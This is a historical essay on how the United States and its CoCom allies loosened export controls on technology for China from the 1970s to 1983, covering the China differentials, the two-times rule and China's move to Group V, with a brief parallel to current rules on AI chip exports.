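# Western loosening of technology controls on China in the 1980s and its reversal

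## Western export controls on China before 1980

Between 1980 and 1988 the United States and its allies let China buy more advanced technology than they would sell to the Soviet Union. For much of the Cold War they had treated China, also a communist state, at least as strictly as the Soviet Union. They changed course largely because they had come to see China as a counterweight to Moscow. They stopped loosening controls further after the Chinese government killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. American rules on artificial intelligence (AI) chips also base a country's access on how Washington ranks it, so the earlier episode is a precedent for what happens when a country's rank changes.

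The policy of the 1980s adjusted a much older, two-level system. An international committee agreed which goods to withhold from communist countries, and national governments issued or refused export licences.

### CoCom and its lists

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) started work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with the United States, Britain, France, Italy and the Benelux countries as members. Eight more countries had joined by 1953, including Canada, West Germany and Japan.

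CoCom was not based on a treaty. According to *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, there was probably never even a written agreement. Members had no legal duty to follow CoCom's decisions, and CoCom could not punish a member that ignored them. At first, American aid held the group together. In the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to cut off aid to any country that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc. It never did, and by 1955 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the aid.

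CoCom kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods. Members seldom argued about the first two, but the industrial list was harder to agree on because it held dual-use items, goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers. The industrial list had three grades. Members agreed not to sell anything on International List I to communist countries without special permission. They could sell items on List II up to a fixed quantity, and items on List III if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale. Members revised the lists every few years. According to one estimate in OTA's study, the embargo list had 285 items in January 1952, 118 in July 1958 and 149 in March 1976.

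A government that wanted to make a particular sale of an embargoed item submitted an exception request. Delegates met weekly to consider these requests, and since decisions had to be unanimous, a single objection could block a sale. Rejections were rare. Of 1,087 requests in 1977, members rejected 31, with the United States objecting in 30 of those cases, while another 176 still awaited a decision. Computers made up 63 per cent of the value of the exceptions that CoCom approved that year.

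The low refusal rate makes CoCom look more permissive than it was. OTA found that governments often kept awkward cases from the committee, either because they decided they needed no permission or because they preferred to settle the matter directly with other governments. Delays could also have the effect of a refusal. The procedure called for an answer within 18 days, and the United States missed that deadline more often than any other member.

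### Licences and country groups

Member governments, not CoCom, issued export licences, each under its own law. A French firm that wanted to sell an embargoed computer to China applied to the French government. If the government favoured the sale, it asked CoCom for an exception and issued the licence only after the other members had agreed. Governments could apply stricter controls than CoCom's, and the United States usually did.

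The US Commerce Department administered export controls on most civilian goods. It published a Commodity Control List of about 200 entries, most of which also appeared on CoCom's lists. Some 90 to 95 per cent of American exports went under a general licence, a standing permission that required no application. The rest needed a validated licence, which authorised one specific export. Commerce sent some applications for validated licences to other departments, and from 1974 the Secretary of Defense had the right to review exports to communist countries.

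Whether an exporter needed a validated licence depended partly on the destination. American regulations sorted countries into lettered groups, and each entry on the control list named the groups for which the exporter had to apply. The entry for certain heavy metal-working presses, for example, named groups Q, S, T, V, W, Y and Z. Shipments worth up to $1,000 could go to groups T and V without a validated licence, but not to group Q. In the 1980s Washington eased controls on China partly by moving it from one group to another.

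Until 1977, U.S. law identified "controlled" countries by whether they were communist. Congress amended the law that year to require officials to consider other factors as well, including a country's "present and potential relationship to the United States" and its willingness to control what happened to American goods after delivery. The change allowed officials to treat two communist countries differently, although President Carter did not use this flexibility at first.

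### The first China differential and the American embargo

During the Korean War, in which Chinese troops fought an American-led force, Western governments imposed harsher export controls on China than on the Soviet Union. In September 1952 they set up a separate China Committee, CHINCOM, to run them. Dai (2010), in *US Trade Liberalization Policy and China's "Reform and Opening"*, counts 207 items on CHINCOM's China Special List that CoCom did not control for the Soviet bloc. CHINCOM also barred the sale to China of everything on CoCom's lists. The CIA's *Individual Items on Chincom Differential Trade Control Lists* confirms that the gap therefore included goods on Lists II and III, which the Soviet Union could buy in limited quantities or under surveillance. Officials called the gap the "China differential".

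The extra controls on China had an obvious weakness, because the Soviet Union could buy many of the goods and pass them on. Presumably for that reason, the CIA's reviewers asked whether getting round the extra controls on each item imposed "a significant economic cost".

Several allies also had commercial reasons to dislike the differential. Britain had recognised the communist government in January 1950 to protect its business interests, and it traded with the mainland through Hong Kong. In 1957 it dropped the extra controls on its own, and the differential in CoCom collapsed the same year. CHINCOM formally existed until January 1972.

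In September 1957 President Eisenhower approved a policy paper that kept the total American ban on trade with China. According to Dai, the reasoning was that relaxing the ban would have lasting political and psychological effects and would seriously weaken the American position in the Far East. *United States Policy Regarding Technology Transfer to the People's Republic of China* (Nimmo, 1984) adds that the United States restricted some 1,100 items that communist countries could get freely from other CoCom members and elsewhere. By the late 1960s the embargo seems to have denied China little except the chance to buy from American companies.

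*Computers for China* (Gong 2025) describes how President Nixon dismantled the US embargo on China in stages. In December 1969 he let American companies buy Chinese goods through third countries. In April 1970 he authorised selective export licences, and within months the Commerce Department was allowing the export to China of Italian dump trucks with General Motors engines. He lifted the total embargo in April 1971, and in June he published a list of 47 categories of non-strategic goods that American firms could sell, from farm products to cars and steel. Nixon mainly wanted to signal goodwill to Beijing, but the State Department had also argued in 1969 that easing US controls to CoCom's level would help American firms compete and reduce friction with Japan and Britain.

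The effect on trade was small at first. About forty American businesspeople attended the Canton trade fair in April 1972, and their contracts came to $1.78 million, less than one per cent of the fair's total.

### The second differential

While Nixon was dismantling the American embargo, CoCom had a second China differential in force. It is much less well known than the first, and OTA's history omits it, going straight from the end of the first differential in 1957 to equal treatment in 1979. The omission is understandable given CoCom's secrecy. Gong found the second differential in the archives of the Japanese Foreign Ministry.

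The measure covered 42 items. Members stopped processing licences to export these to China, while simplifying the procedure for the Soviet Union, in order to hinder China's nuclear weapons tests. Gong dates the measure to 1968 in one place and 1969 in another. Both dates may refer to the same decision, since members were arguing over the lists in late 1968 and a revised list dates from September 1969.

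Computers caused the most disagreement. At CoCom's meetings in November 1968, the American delegation argued that computers could improve the yield of nuclear warheads and the accuracy of missiles. It said that "no computers as defined by the Coordinating Committee should be exported" to China. Britain wanted to relax controls on machines meant for civilian work such as geological prospecting or a census. Japan had told the State Department a month earlier that it would not accept tighter computer controls on China.

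The differential soon worked against American interests as well. In March 1972 the State Department pointed out that it hurt American firms more than their competitors, because the embargo covered the more sophisticated American machines but not simpler foreign ones. The Defense Department resisted, but Nixon sided with State. An editorial note to *National Security Decision Memorandum 170* quotes a June 1972 instruction that American officials should seek an end to differential treatment of China in CoCom "as a general principle". If members still wanted stricter treatment for a particular item, the Americans were to try for a "disguised differential", presumably a rule that looked neutral but affected China more.

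CoCom took longer to change. Before Prime Minister Tanaka's visit to Beijing in September 1972, a Japanese firm suggested that he take computers as gifts. His government liked the idea but could not get CoCom's approval, because the differential barred exports of even fairly simple machines to China. By March 1975 members had removed 41 of the 42 items, leaving only computers.

By then, Nixon had brought American rules for China into line with those for the Soviet bloc. The White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974), dated 14 March, ordered that restrictions on computer exports to China be "identical to those applied to East European countries and the Soviet Union". It also raised the processing limit for all these countries to 32 million bits per second, from 8 million under the old "easy access" procedure. Faster machines needed case-by-case review and a demonstrably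 peaceful use. The know-how to design and build computers stayed restricted. A week earlier, in the White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 246* (1974), Nixon had kept the existing demands for information about who would use a product and for what, and had applied them to China.

Nixon could change American practice on his own, but changing CoCom's rules required every member's consent. CoCom therefore still treated China and the Soviet Union differently on computer exports a year after his order of March 1974. By 1979, OTA reported, the same CoCom controls applied to both countries.

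### The even-handed policy

Presidents Ford and Carter inherited a policy of applying the same export restrictions to China and the Soviet Union, which American officials called even-handed. Both men wanted to preserve détente, the easing of tensions with Moscow. Soviet leaders were already angry that Congress had restricted their credit and tied normal tariffs to freedom of emigration, and a concession to China alone would have given them another grievance.

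In practice the policy could look like a refusal to sell. In February 1975 the American firm Burroughs planned to sell China its B-7700 computer, which it claimed was no more capable than computers already sold to the Soviet Union. A board of the Secretaries of Commerce, State and Defense rejected the application that September because it considered the machine too sophisticated for China. When the Chinese vice-premier Deng Xiaoping complained to President Ford in December, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger answered that the United States would not sell computers capable of ten million operations per second to China or the Soviet Union. If Burroughs's comparison was accurate, the United States was treating China more strictly than the Soviet Union, though the company had an obvious interest in making that comparison.

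The larger difficulty was that other countries were willing to sell to China. In 1973 China launched a plan to spend $4.3 billion on foreign plants and machinery. It preferred to buy from countries with which it had full diplomatic relations, and the United States did not have them until 1979. In 1973 Chinese leaders approved buying steel rolling mills from West Germany and Japan even though an American offer was cheaper. The allies had long wanted a shorter control list. Johnson (1973), in *Study of the COCOM System*, told Nixon that America's partners were "constantly seeking reductions" and that commercial pressure was making the problem worse.

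In 1973 Britain asked for American approval to sell China the Rolls-Royce Spey jet engine with an afterburner, a military product with no peaceful use. Kissinger warned in his *Memorandum From the President's National Security Adviser (Kissinger) to President Nixon* that open approval would "probably be the final blow" to strategic controls on communist countries. But that July he privately told the British ambassador, "For reasons of our own we want to strengthen China", in a conversation printed with Sonnenfeldt's *Proposed UK Sale of Spey 202 Engine to PRC*, and he had American officials oppose the sale only quietly. Britain concluded the deal in December 1975, outside CoCom and despite reservations from several members, including the United States.

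France pushed hardest for computer sales to China. In October 1976, after French pressure, the Ford administration agreed to the sale of the Cyber 172, a powerful American-designed computer, for oil exploration. France submitted five requests to CoCom for such sales that year, compared with Britain's one. British companies noticed, and in October 1977 Ralph Murray, a governor of the BBC, warned State Department officials that disagreement over China controls would cause friction between the two governments.

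By 1978 CoCom members were competing over which of them could request an exception. The Carter administration approved the sale of an IBM 370/138 computer to a factory in Shenyang and sent the case to CoCom. Japan objected that it should make the request instead, because the main parts came from outside the United States and IBM's Japanese subsidiary had assembled the machine. West Germany, which had had similar trouble with IBM, agreed. The United States withdrew its request in September, Japan submitted one, and CoCom approved it.

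In February 1979 the State Department adopted a new approach under which allies were to raise sales of sensitive items to China with Washington "bilaterally at the highest political level" and avoid discussing any special arrangement for China in CoCom. The United States still claimed to treat China and the Soviet Union alike, but it had begun to settle Chinese cases with its allies one at a time.

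## The argument for treating China better than the Soviet Union

### From Mondale's visit to Reagan's decision

Vice President Walter Mondale dropped the claim that the United States treated China and the Soviet Union equally in August 1979, when he brought Deng Xiaoping a list of concessions. The United States would lend China up to $2 billion through its Export-Import Bank, insure American investments there and ask Congress to lower tariffs on Chinese goods. The Carter administration had just declared China a "friendly country" under American law, so federal agencies could sell it technical help with projects such as dams and harbours.

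Mondale also announced two export approvals, one for equipment that processed data from infrared sensors and the other for a Lockheed executive jet with a very advanced engine. Washington had licensed neither for the Soviet Union. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the meeting, Mondale told Deng that "we are beginning to differentiate between you and the Soviet Union" and that the Americans were working on a similar distinction in CoCom. Deng thanked him and asked for more, saying that China was having difficulty buying even a computer a fifth as fast as the one Kissinger had refused him in 1975.

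In December 1979, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown prepared to visit Beijing, he and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance gave President Carter rival views on how differently to treat China and the Soviet Union. Neither wanted to sell China arms, and both thought some difference in treatment was justified, but they disagreed about dual-use technology. Vance, in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, wanted to export it only with "adequate reason to believe diversion to military purposes is unlikely". Brown, in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to President Carter*, wanted officials also to consider how much harm diversion would do to the United States. Under his test, Washington could sell China an item that it would refuse the Soviet Union even if the risk of diversion were the same, because, he argued, China was less able to exploit the military uses and less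 likely to turn them to hostile ends.

The new policy predated the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Soviet troops invaded in the last week of December and Brown reached Beijing in early January, but Mondale had made his promise four months before the invasion. Brown had originally proposed going to China in October, in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to Secretary of State Vance*. The main item he offered, a ground station to receive data from the American Landsat D satellite, had come up in Mondale's talks with Deng. *Technology Transfer and Security Assessment*, a memorandum released by the National Reconnaissance Office, describes an intelligence review of that sale that was due to finish in mid-December.

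The invasion did change what Washington would sell. In December both secretaries had opposed supplying technology for military use. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 8 January records Brown telling Deng that the United States still would not sell arms but would discuss other military equipment, such as warning radar. The invasion also weakened opposition at home. Sutter's brief for Congress, *China-U.S.-Soviet Relations* (1981), found that it undercut officials who favoured an even-handed policy, while China's angry reaction reassured those who had doubted that China would stay anti-Soviet. By September 1980 the administration had approved hundreds of licences for advanced electronics and military support equipment.

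President Reagan went further. In June 1981 his Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, announced in Beijing that the United States would consider lethal weapons sales to China case by case. For civilian goods the administration adopted the two-times rule, which let China buy technology twice as advanced as what the Soviet Union could buy before invading Afghanistan. The website for The Hundred-Year Marathon, a book by the China specialist Michael Pillsbury, lists a presidential decision of 22 September 1981 that set general principles for reviewing Chinese requests for munitions and technology.

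### A shared enemy

Supporters of the policy began with the claim that China and the West had a common enemy in the Soviet Union. Deng made this case to every senior American he met. At his second meeting with Mondale, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he compared Soviet strategy to a barbell, with one weight in the Pacific and South-East Asia, the other in the Middle East, and the Malacca Straits as the bar. China had also acted on its hostility to Moscow by attacking Vietnam, a Soviet ally, in early 1979 and by letting the United States run an intelligence station in western China to replace those the Americans had lost in Iran.

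The two countries shared an enemy, but their aims differed. In Beijing, Brown spent more time asking for Chinese support for UN sanctions against Iran than on any other subject, and he failed to get it. In *Telegram From Secretary of Defense Harold Brown to President Carter*, he concluded that the Chinese wanted "to keep their options open", even with the Soviets. China had opened talks with Moscow in the autumn of 1979 and suspended them only after the invasion of Afghanistan. Some analysts cited by Sutter thought that Beijing had used its ties with Washington for its own ends, presenting them as American support in its quarrel with Vietnam.

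*Deng Xiaoping and Jimmy Carter* (Peng, 2020) argues that Deng proposed cooperation against the Soviet Union mainly to get Western military and dual-use technology, with which he hoped to modernise the army and gain an advantage over Taiwan. This is consistent with his talks with Mondale, in which he asked for warplanes like the F-15 and F-16 almost immediately after thanking Mondale. But a leader who feared a Soviet attack would have asked for the same aircraft, so the request alone does not show which motive came first.

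China's alignment with Washington began to loosen soon after Reagan's decision. In October 1981 the Chinese foreign minister left Washington with no sign of progress on American arms sales to Taiwan. That month, sources in Moscow reported that the Soviet Union had proposed reviving talks with China. In September 1982 the Chinese Communist Party adopted what it called an independent foreign policy, aligned with neither superpower, and Chinese and Soviet diplomats resumed talks in October. The first premise of the American policy had therefore weakened before Washington's largest relaxation of export controls, in 1983.

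Defenders of the policy could reply that China was independent but not neutral. According to the Nautilus Institute's *1984 CINCPAC China Assessment*, which summarises the views of the US Pacific Command, China still regarded the Soviet Union as the main foreign threat to its security. That was probably right, but it gives only limited support to the case for technology sales. If China feared the Soviet Union for its own reasons, it would have resisted Soviet pressure whether or not American companies sold it computers.

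### A stronger China and the Soviet response

Supporters of the policy also argued that Western technology would make China a heavier burden on the Soviet military. Deng told Mondale that the Soviet Union kept a million men on the Chinese border, and that the West would come to no harm if it had to keep two million there. American supporters feared that if Moscow and Beijing made peace, the Soviet Union could move forces from the Chinese border towards Europe and the Middle East. *Getting China Wrong*, a book on American policy towards China, quotes a 1981 State Department memorandum which argued that a weak China would serve "only the interests of our adversaries".

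Brown also saw military ties with China as a way to threaten the Soviet Union. He advised Carter to do a little with the Chinese so that Moscow would see how much more the United States could do if the Soviets behaved aggressively. Brown's successor, Caspar Weinberger, made such a threat in April 1981, when he said that the American response to Soviet intervention in Poland could include selling weapons to China. But once the United States carried out a threat by selling China something, it could no longer offer to withhold it in return for Soviet restraint.

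Vance agreed that the possibility of closer military ties had helped to deter Moscow, but he thought that actually developing them was more likely to produce "strategic claustrophobia and irrationality" than moderation. Nimmo describes how that might happen. The Soviet Union could respond to Western sales by building up its own forces, which would leave China less secure. Moscow had already signed a treaty with Vietnam in 1978, apparently in part to encircle China. Some planners in Sutter's account feared that if the United States sold arms to China, the Soviet Union might attack China as the weaker partner.

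The Soviet response in 1981 was milder than that. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, called Haig's announcement a "dangerous game" and demanded a "resolute rebuff" without saying what form it should take. If the reports from Moscow that October were accurate, the Soviet leadership then tried to improve relations with Beijing. The critics had been right that Washington could not control how the other two powers responded, though most had worried about confrontation rather than reconciliation.

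There is also little sign that the tilt towards China moderated Soviet behaviour. Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989. A small group of analysts had argued from the start that American ties with China had little effect on Moscow either way, and that Washington should pursue them for their own sake.

### Ties, reform and Senator Garn's warning

Supporters also hoped trade in technology would change China. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Transfer to China* (1987) lists the need for new technology among the main reasons China ended its isolation in the 1970s. Deng and his allies' programme depended on opening the economy, giving factories more autonomy and reducing the party's role in running them. If the West refused to sell, their opponents at home could say the opening had failed. Sales would strengthen the reformers and give China more to lose from a break with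 the West.

It is unclear how much influence this gave Washington, and OTA's study gives two answers. Its foreword calls American decisions on technology "an important determinant" of China's future course. But its summary says that China's growth depended far more on conditions inside China than on American actions, and that Washington could at best reinforce choices Chinese leaders had already made. The summary fits the study's economic findings better. China's output had grown faster than the 7 per cent or so a year that its plans required, mainly because the government had loosened its controls, and new technology had so far made only a minor contribution.

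The best-known critic of this hope was Jake Garn, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. He thought the United States had already tried this with the Soviet Union. Nimmo quotes him as saying in 1983 that during détente in the early 1970s "the floodgates of technology were opened", and that the Soviets took what they wanted for their military but "refused to change their aggressive, imperialist policies". Garn asked how Congress could know that China would not one day use American technology against the United States too. His example, which Nimmo also records, was the Soviet missile that had just destroyed a Korean airliner, which he said was probably a copy of the American Sidewinder. This was a poor example, since Soviet engineers had copied the Sidewinder around 1960, a decade before détente.

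Garn's underlying point was better. A seller cannot take technology back if the buyer later becomes unfriendly. The usual reply was that China was much poorer and weaker than the Soviet Union and had different relations with Washington. China was also reforming its economy in the 1980s, as the Soviet Union had not done in the 1970s. These differences were real, but they concerned China's strength and policies at the time. Garn was asking about its future intentions, which nobody could know in 1983.

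Selling technology could also strain the relationship it was supposed to strengthen. Deng told Mondale that the concessions of August 1979 were "not entirely sufficient", and five months later he told Brown that the scope of technology transfer was "too narrow". Brown warned Carter that China wanted far more than the United States could prudently supply, and that it would be hard to keep this from becoming an irritant. A Chinese request to buy American police equipment, reported by the *New York Times* in September 1980, also started a dispute within the Carter administration over whether to allow such sales to a government with China's human rights record.

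### China's weakness and its neighbours' fears

Even officials who disagreed about the tilt agreed that China was weak. Vance called it "technologically and militarily backward" and judged that it did not then directly threaten the United States or its allies. The Nautilus Institute's *1980 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000) notes that China was not prominent in the American threat assessment for 1980, which focused on the Soviet build-up, Iran and Korea. By 1983, supporters of looser controls were arguing that China could not endanger American security unless the West sold it the most advanced military systems in large quantities.

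These assessments mostly compared China with the superpowers, but Taiwan and the smaller countries of South-East Asia had to compare it with themselves. Critics warned that China might eventually use its new strength in places that mattered to the United States, including Taiwan, Korea and Japan. Nimmo adds that sales of militarily useful technology could suggest a closer security relationship than existed, which would alarm China's smaller neighbours and perhaps Japan.

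American officials took these fears into account. In February 1980, Holbrooke reported in *Briefing Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State* that the Defense Department and the Joint Staff had checked China's list of requests for possible harm to America's Asian friends and allies as well as to the United States. Such a review could identify the danger of a missile or a fighter aircraft, but it was much less useful for a general-purpose computer, which China could apply to any military problem.

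Taiwan was also the issue most likely to divide Washington and Beijing. The United States was considering arming both China and Taiwan, whose dispute was unresolved. Geng Biao, the vice-premier who dealt with military affairs, warned Brown in January 1980 that China could not accept American arms sales to the island in the long term. That May, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent him a paper, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, that called Taiwan "a major impediment" to a security relationship with China.

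The argument that China was weak was also in tension with the argument that it tied down Soviet troops. Supporters needed China to be strong enough to threaten the Soviet Union but too weak to threaten Taiwan. Both could be true for a while, because defending a land border takes different forces from crossing a strait. But the more the policy modernised China, the less its weakness served as a safeguard. Officials could limit that risk by selling slowly and holding back the most sensitive items, but they could not remove it, because Chinese engineers would keep what they had learned even if relations soured. OTA warned in 1987 that the United States should protect itself against the risk that its interests and China's "will again diverge".

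### Competition from allies

The most practical argument was that refusing to sell would achieve nothing, because Japan and Western Europe would take the business. Deng told Mondale that France had already agreed to provide the equivalent of $7 billion in credit, and Vance cited growing pressure from allies as a reason to change CoCom's procedures.

Deng gave a different account of what the allies would sell. He complained that many Japanese and European products contained American components, and that their makers used this as a reason to refuse China. "So the bottleneck remains on your side," he told Mondale. He said China had asked France and other European countries for warplanes, but "they do not dare sell it to us". Only Britain had offered one, the Harrier, which he considered of limited use. If Deng was right, Washington could still block many of the sales that mattered most, although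 he had reason to exaggerate American responsibility. Washington was also partly responsible for the competition it complained of because, as Mondale told Deng, it had "not discouraged" allies from selling China military equipment.

The stronger version of the argument was that the United States should accept looser rules for China in order to keep strict ones for the Soviet Union. CoCom was voluntary, so it depended on its members believing that the rules made sense. In February 1980 officials from State, Defense and the National Security Council warned, in a paper attached to Holbrooke's memorandum, that if the most important sales to China were left outside the committee, members might be tempted to bypass it on major sales to the Soviet Union as well. The next month the United States took a formal proposal to CoCom.

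### Strategy and commerce

The Carter administration's papers suggest that strategy mattered more than trade in the decision to favour China. Commercial interest alone would have favoured selling to both communist powers. After the invasion of Afghanistan, Washington stopped high-technology sales to the Soviet Union while expanding them to China, a contrast that only strategy explains. In their December memoranda, Vance and Brown argued almost entirely about Soviet reactions, allied opinion and military risk. Vance mentioned commercial interests in passing, and Brown referred once to prosperity. But secretaries of state and defence would be expected to focus on strategy, and the Commerce Department's papers might give a different impression.

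The Reagan administration put more weight on trade. It explained its export policy by citing both the national interest in "a strong, secure and friendly China" and the need to give American companies flexible and predictable rules. According to Nimmo, who draws partly on testimony by Commerce officials, the main purposes of the new 1983 guidelines were to help China modernise and join the world economy, and to let American businesses profit from the trade. Former President Nixon predicted in 1983 that two-way trade could reach $25 billion by 1993.

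The administration still made the strategic argument, and a 1984 presidential directive described support for China's modernisation as a strategic interest. But American companies had good reason to want looser controls whether or not Beijing sided with Washington against Moscow. This probably helps explain why the United States kept relaxing its rules after China declared its independence from both superpowers in 1982.

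## How the United States moved China between destination groups

Between 1965 and 1983 the United States placed China in four of its lettered country groups in turn: Z, Y, P and V. Each move put China in a less restricted group, but Washington's treatment of a country depended only partly on its group. *The 1983 Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (Lee 1985) reproduces the codes that linked goods to groups in the mid-1980s. Goods coded A, which CoCom controlled, needed a validated licence for every group, so moving a country to a new group could change how officials reviewed the application but could not exempt the goods. Goods coded D needed a licence for groups Q, S, W, Y and Z but not for T or V, so a move from Y to V could remove the requirement.

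### Groups Z and Y

The United States set up the country groups when it revised its export regulations on 1 January 1965, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (1997). It put China in Group Z, the most restricted, which Nimmo says also contained Cuba, North Korea and North Vietnam.

The United States imposed its embargo on China before placing the country in Group Z, and ended it before moving the country out. The Commerce Department effectively banned exports to China in December 1950, and the Treasury separately froze Chinese assets and barred financial dealings under the Trading With the Enemy Act. From 11 June 1971, American firms could ship wheat and non-strategic goods to China under a general licence, but China stayed in Group Z for another eight months.

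The United States moved China to Group Y on 15 February 1972, just before Nixon's trip to Beijing, according to the Congressional Research Service. Lee attributes the move to the regulations that followed the Export Administration Act of 1979, but that is probably a mistake, since Nimmo also dates the move to shortly after the embargo ended.

Group Y contained the Soviet Union and most of its Eastern European allies. China now had the same formal status as the Soviet Union, though Washington kept stricter rules for computer sales to China until 1974. Exporters still needed validated licences for strategic goods, the Defense Department could still review licence applications, and CoCom still had to approve exceptions. The Treasury did not unfreeze China's old assets until January 1980.

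### Group P

On 25 April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Commerce Department moved China from Group Y to a new Group P, which had no other members. The regulations also gave Romania, another communist country, its own group, Q.

Lee calls the change ostensibly "nothing more than symbolic", because officials kept processing Chinese applications through the system for Group Y, with the same reviews by Commerce, Defense and CoCom. The Carter administration did loosen the reviewers' guidelines to allow civilian goods with possible military uses unless the government could show a reason to refuse them. But the same people applied the new guidelines, and they were slow to approve anything.

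At a National Security Council meeting on 4 June 1981, more than a year after the creation of Group P, Defense Secretary Weinberger complained that the United States still treated China "on the same basis as the USSR". Secretary of State Haig said that Carter had made promises to the Chinese and "our bureaucracy would not cooperate". The minutes are in the Reagan Library's *NSC 00012 June 4, 1981 (2)* (1981).

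Two days earlier a Chinese official had called at the State Department to ask about three computer cases:

- A Beijing hospital had ordered a General Electric CAT scanner in March 1979 and was still waiting for it.
- The United Nations had ordered twelve IBM computers for China's census, and Washington had approved one.
- Japan had asked CoCom to approve a Hitachi computer, and the Chinese had heard that every member except the United States had agreed.

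Admiral Bobby Inman of the CIA told the meeting that officials had moved slowly because they feared the Soviet Union would want whatever China got. He expected the resistance to disappear once Washington treated the two countries separately. The regulations had already put them in separate groups in April 1980, so giving China a new group letter had evidently not been enough to end the resistance.

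### The two-times rule

Reagan approved the two-times rule at the same meeting. The options ranged from keeping Carter's practice to removing China from CoCom's controls, and the Secretaries of State, Defense and Commerce jointly backed what one White House aide called the "low option". Haig admitted that the council's staff had not had time to review it. National security adviser Richard Allen noted "in passing" that the new level would be twice what the Soviet Union had received before it invaded Afghanistan, and the minutes record no discussion of how to measure that. The written decision added that China would still rank below countries like India, even though India had a major military relationship with Moscow.

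In March 1983 Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige explained to the White House why the rule was not working. His memorandum, *PRC Export Licensing Policy* (1983), describes a control list of more than 400 product categories and well over 100,000 products. After almost two years, Commerce and Defense had agreed on what the rule meant for 32 categories, which accounted for about 30 per cent of applications for China. They decided the rest case by case.

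One problem was that most products had no single quantity to double. Officials judged a computer for China on 14 technical parameters, compared with two for a non-communist country, so a machine with an acceptable processing speed could still fail on its memory or graphic display. For the speed of disk memory, the agencies could agree only on a limit below twice the Soviet level. This mattered because computers made up almost 41 per cent of Chinese applications, according to charts filed with a letter by Keyworth (1982), Reagan's science adviser.

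For some products, doubling what the United States sold the Soviet Union did not produce a usable limit for China. The United States sold the Soviets no mask aligners, which are machines used in making computer chips, so Commerce and Defense had to set a separate limit. They agreed to use equipment for making 4K memory chips as the standard and to consider equipment for chips between 4K and 16K case by case. By then 64K chips were widely available in non-communist countries, and several of those countries were developing the capacity to make 256K chips.

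The baseline was also fixed at what the Soviet Union had bought before the end of 1979, while the products available to non-communist countries kept improving. Washington had allowed China twice the baseline, but a single generation of memory chips, from 64K to 256K, brought a fourfold increase. For analogue-to-digital converters, which turn physical signals into digital data, the limit for China was 100 kilohertz, while the best available to non-communist countries ran at 50,000 kilohertz.

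Even an item below the two-times threshold could fail a security review. In the White House's *Munitions/Technology Transfer to the People's Republic of China* (1981), Reagan had ordered officials to minimise the risks in four "special mission areas": nuclear weapons and their delivery systems, anti-submarine warfare, electronic warfare and intelligence gathering. Under further guidance in May 1982, agencies were to lean towards approval unless an export posed a "major risk to national security". Baldrige objected that the wording seemed to make any contribution to Chinese capability in the four areas a major risk, whether or not the item exceeded the threshold. He wrote that Defense had ignored the threshold in a number of cases.

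Baldrige was a party to this dispute, and Defense could reasonably have answered that the danger from a Chinese computer depends on what China does with it, not on how it compares with one the Soviet Union bought in 1979. But the White House science office reached much the same conclusion as Baldrige. In a paper circulated with the State Department's *Technology Transfer for China* (1983), the office found that the rule and the security controls together often left China with goods not substantially different from those Washington allowed the Soviet bloc, which defeated the rule's purpose.

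### Contradictory signals in 1982

American policy on technology exports to China was hard to follow in 1982. In May the administration told its agencies to lean towards approving exports to China. In June Ambassador Walter Stoessel described China to American businesspeople as "a friendly country with which we are not allied". At the same time, Nimmo reports, the administration tightened licensing because of intelligence that technology was leaking to China and the Soviet Union. In September it licensed the sale to China of a sophisticated computer of a type used in the United States to simulate missile flights.

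By December officials were arguing over another such machine, the HYSHARE 700. Its hardware dated from the mid-1970s, but its analogue computers had twice the capability of a downgraded version that Washington had already approved for China. Keyworth supported the sale. He accepted that the machine would help China calculate missile trajectories but thought this would hardly damage American interests, since China's missiles helped deter the Soviet Union, if only marginally. He did not see how Washington could carry out Reagan's policy if it refused everything with even slight potential military value.

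Reagan's directives supported both sides of the argument. Basing policy on the Soviet threat gave some reason to accept a small improvement in Chinese missiles, but nuclear delivery systems were among the areas he had told officials to protect.

The Chinese complained that American officials applied the controls arbitrarily and that the supposedly liberal policy made little difference in practice. The science office reported that technology transfer had become second only to Taiwan as an irritant in relations, and that Washington had approved more than 97 per cent of trade with China by value in 1982. That figure covers all trade, so it probably includes many goods that nobody would have thought of refusing. Chinese leaders noticed the refusals, which involved a few items that China particularly wanted for its modernisation.

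American exporters had their own complaint. They could wait months for a decision while a Japanese or European competitor took the order.

### Group V and the "friendly, non-allied" label

Baldrige did not at first want to put China in the same category as non-communist countries. He listed this as an option in his memorandum of March 1983, but warned that it was "politically unacceptable" and that allies might balk while Washington was asking them to tighten controls on the Soviet Union. He preferred to replace the two-times rule with a limit of 75 per cent of the best technology readily available outside the communist world, which would at least have risen as technology improved. The science office thought this limit, like a rule of four or five times the Soviet level, would be almost as hard to define and administer as the old rule.

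Paul Wolfowitz, then the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, proposed a different package in April. The United States would "symbolically raise" China's access by moving it from Group P to Group V, and raise it in practice by drawing up lists of what officials should approve and refuse. It would also openly accept more risk than before to serve its wider security aims. The policy Reagan adopted closely followed this approach. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Assessment of the Risks and Benefits in Technology Transfer to China* (1983) records that in June he ordered an interagency group to work out the security framework. On 23 November, the Commerce Department moved China into Group V.

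China's new group contained Japan, India, Australia, New Zealand and the NATO countries apart from Canada, which belonged to no group. It also contained the Arab countries and all of Africa except Libya. Membership therefore did not imply an alliance, or even a close friendship, with the United States. Officials called China a "friendly, non-allied" country. Reagan's 1981 directive had used that description for other countries, which were still to have somewhat better access than China. Baldrige, quoted by Nimmo, said the aim was to let Americans sell to China on much the same terms as to other friendly states.

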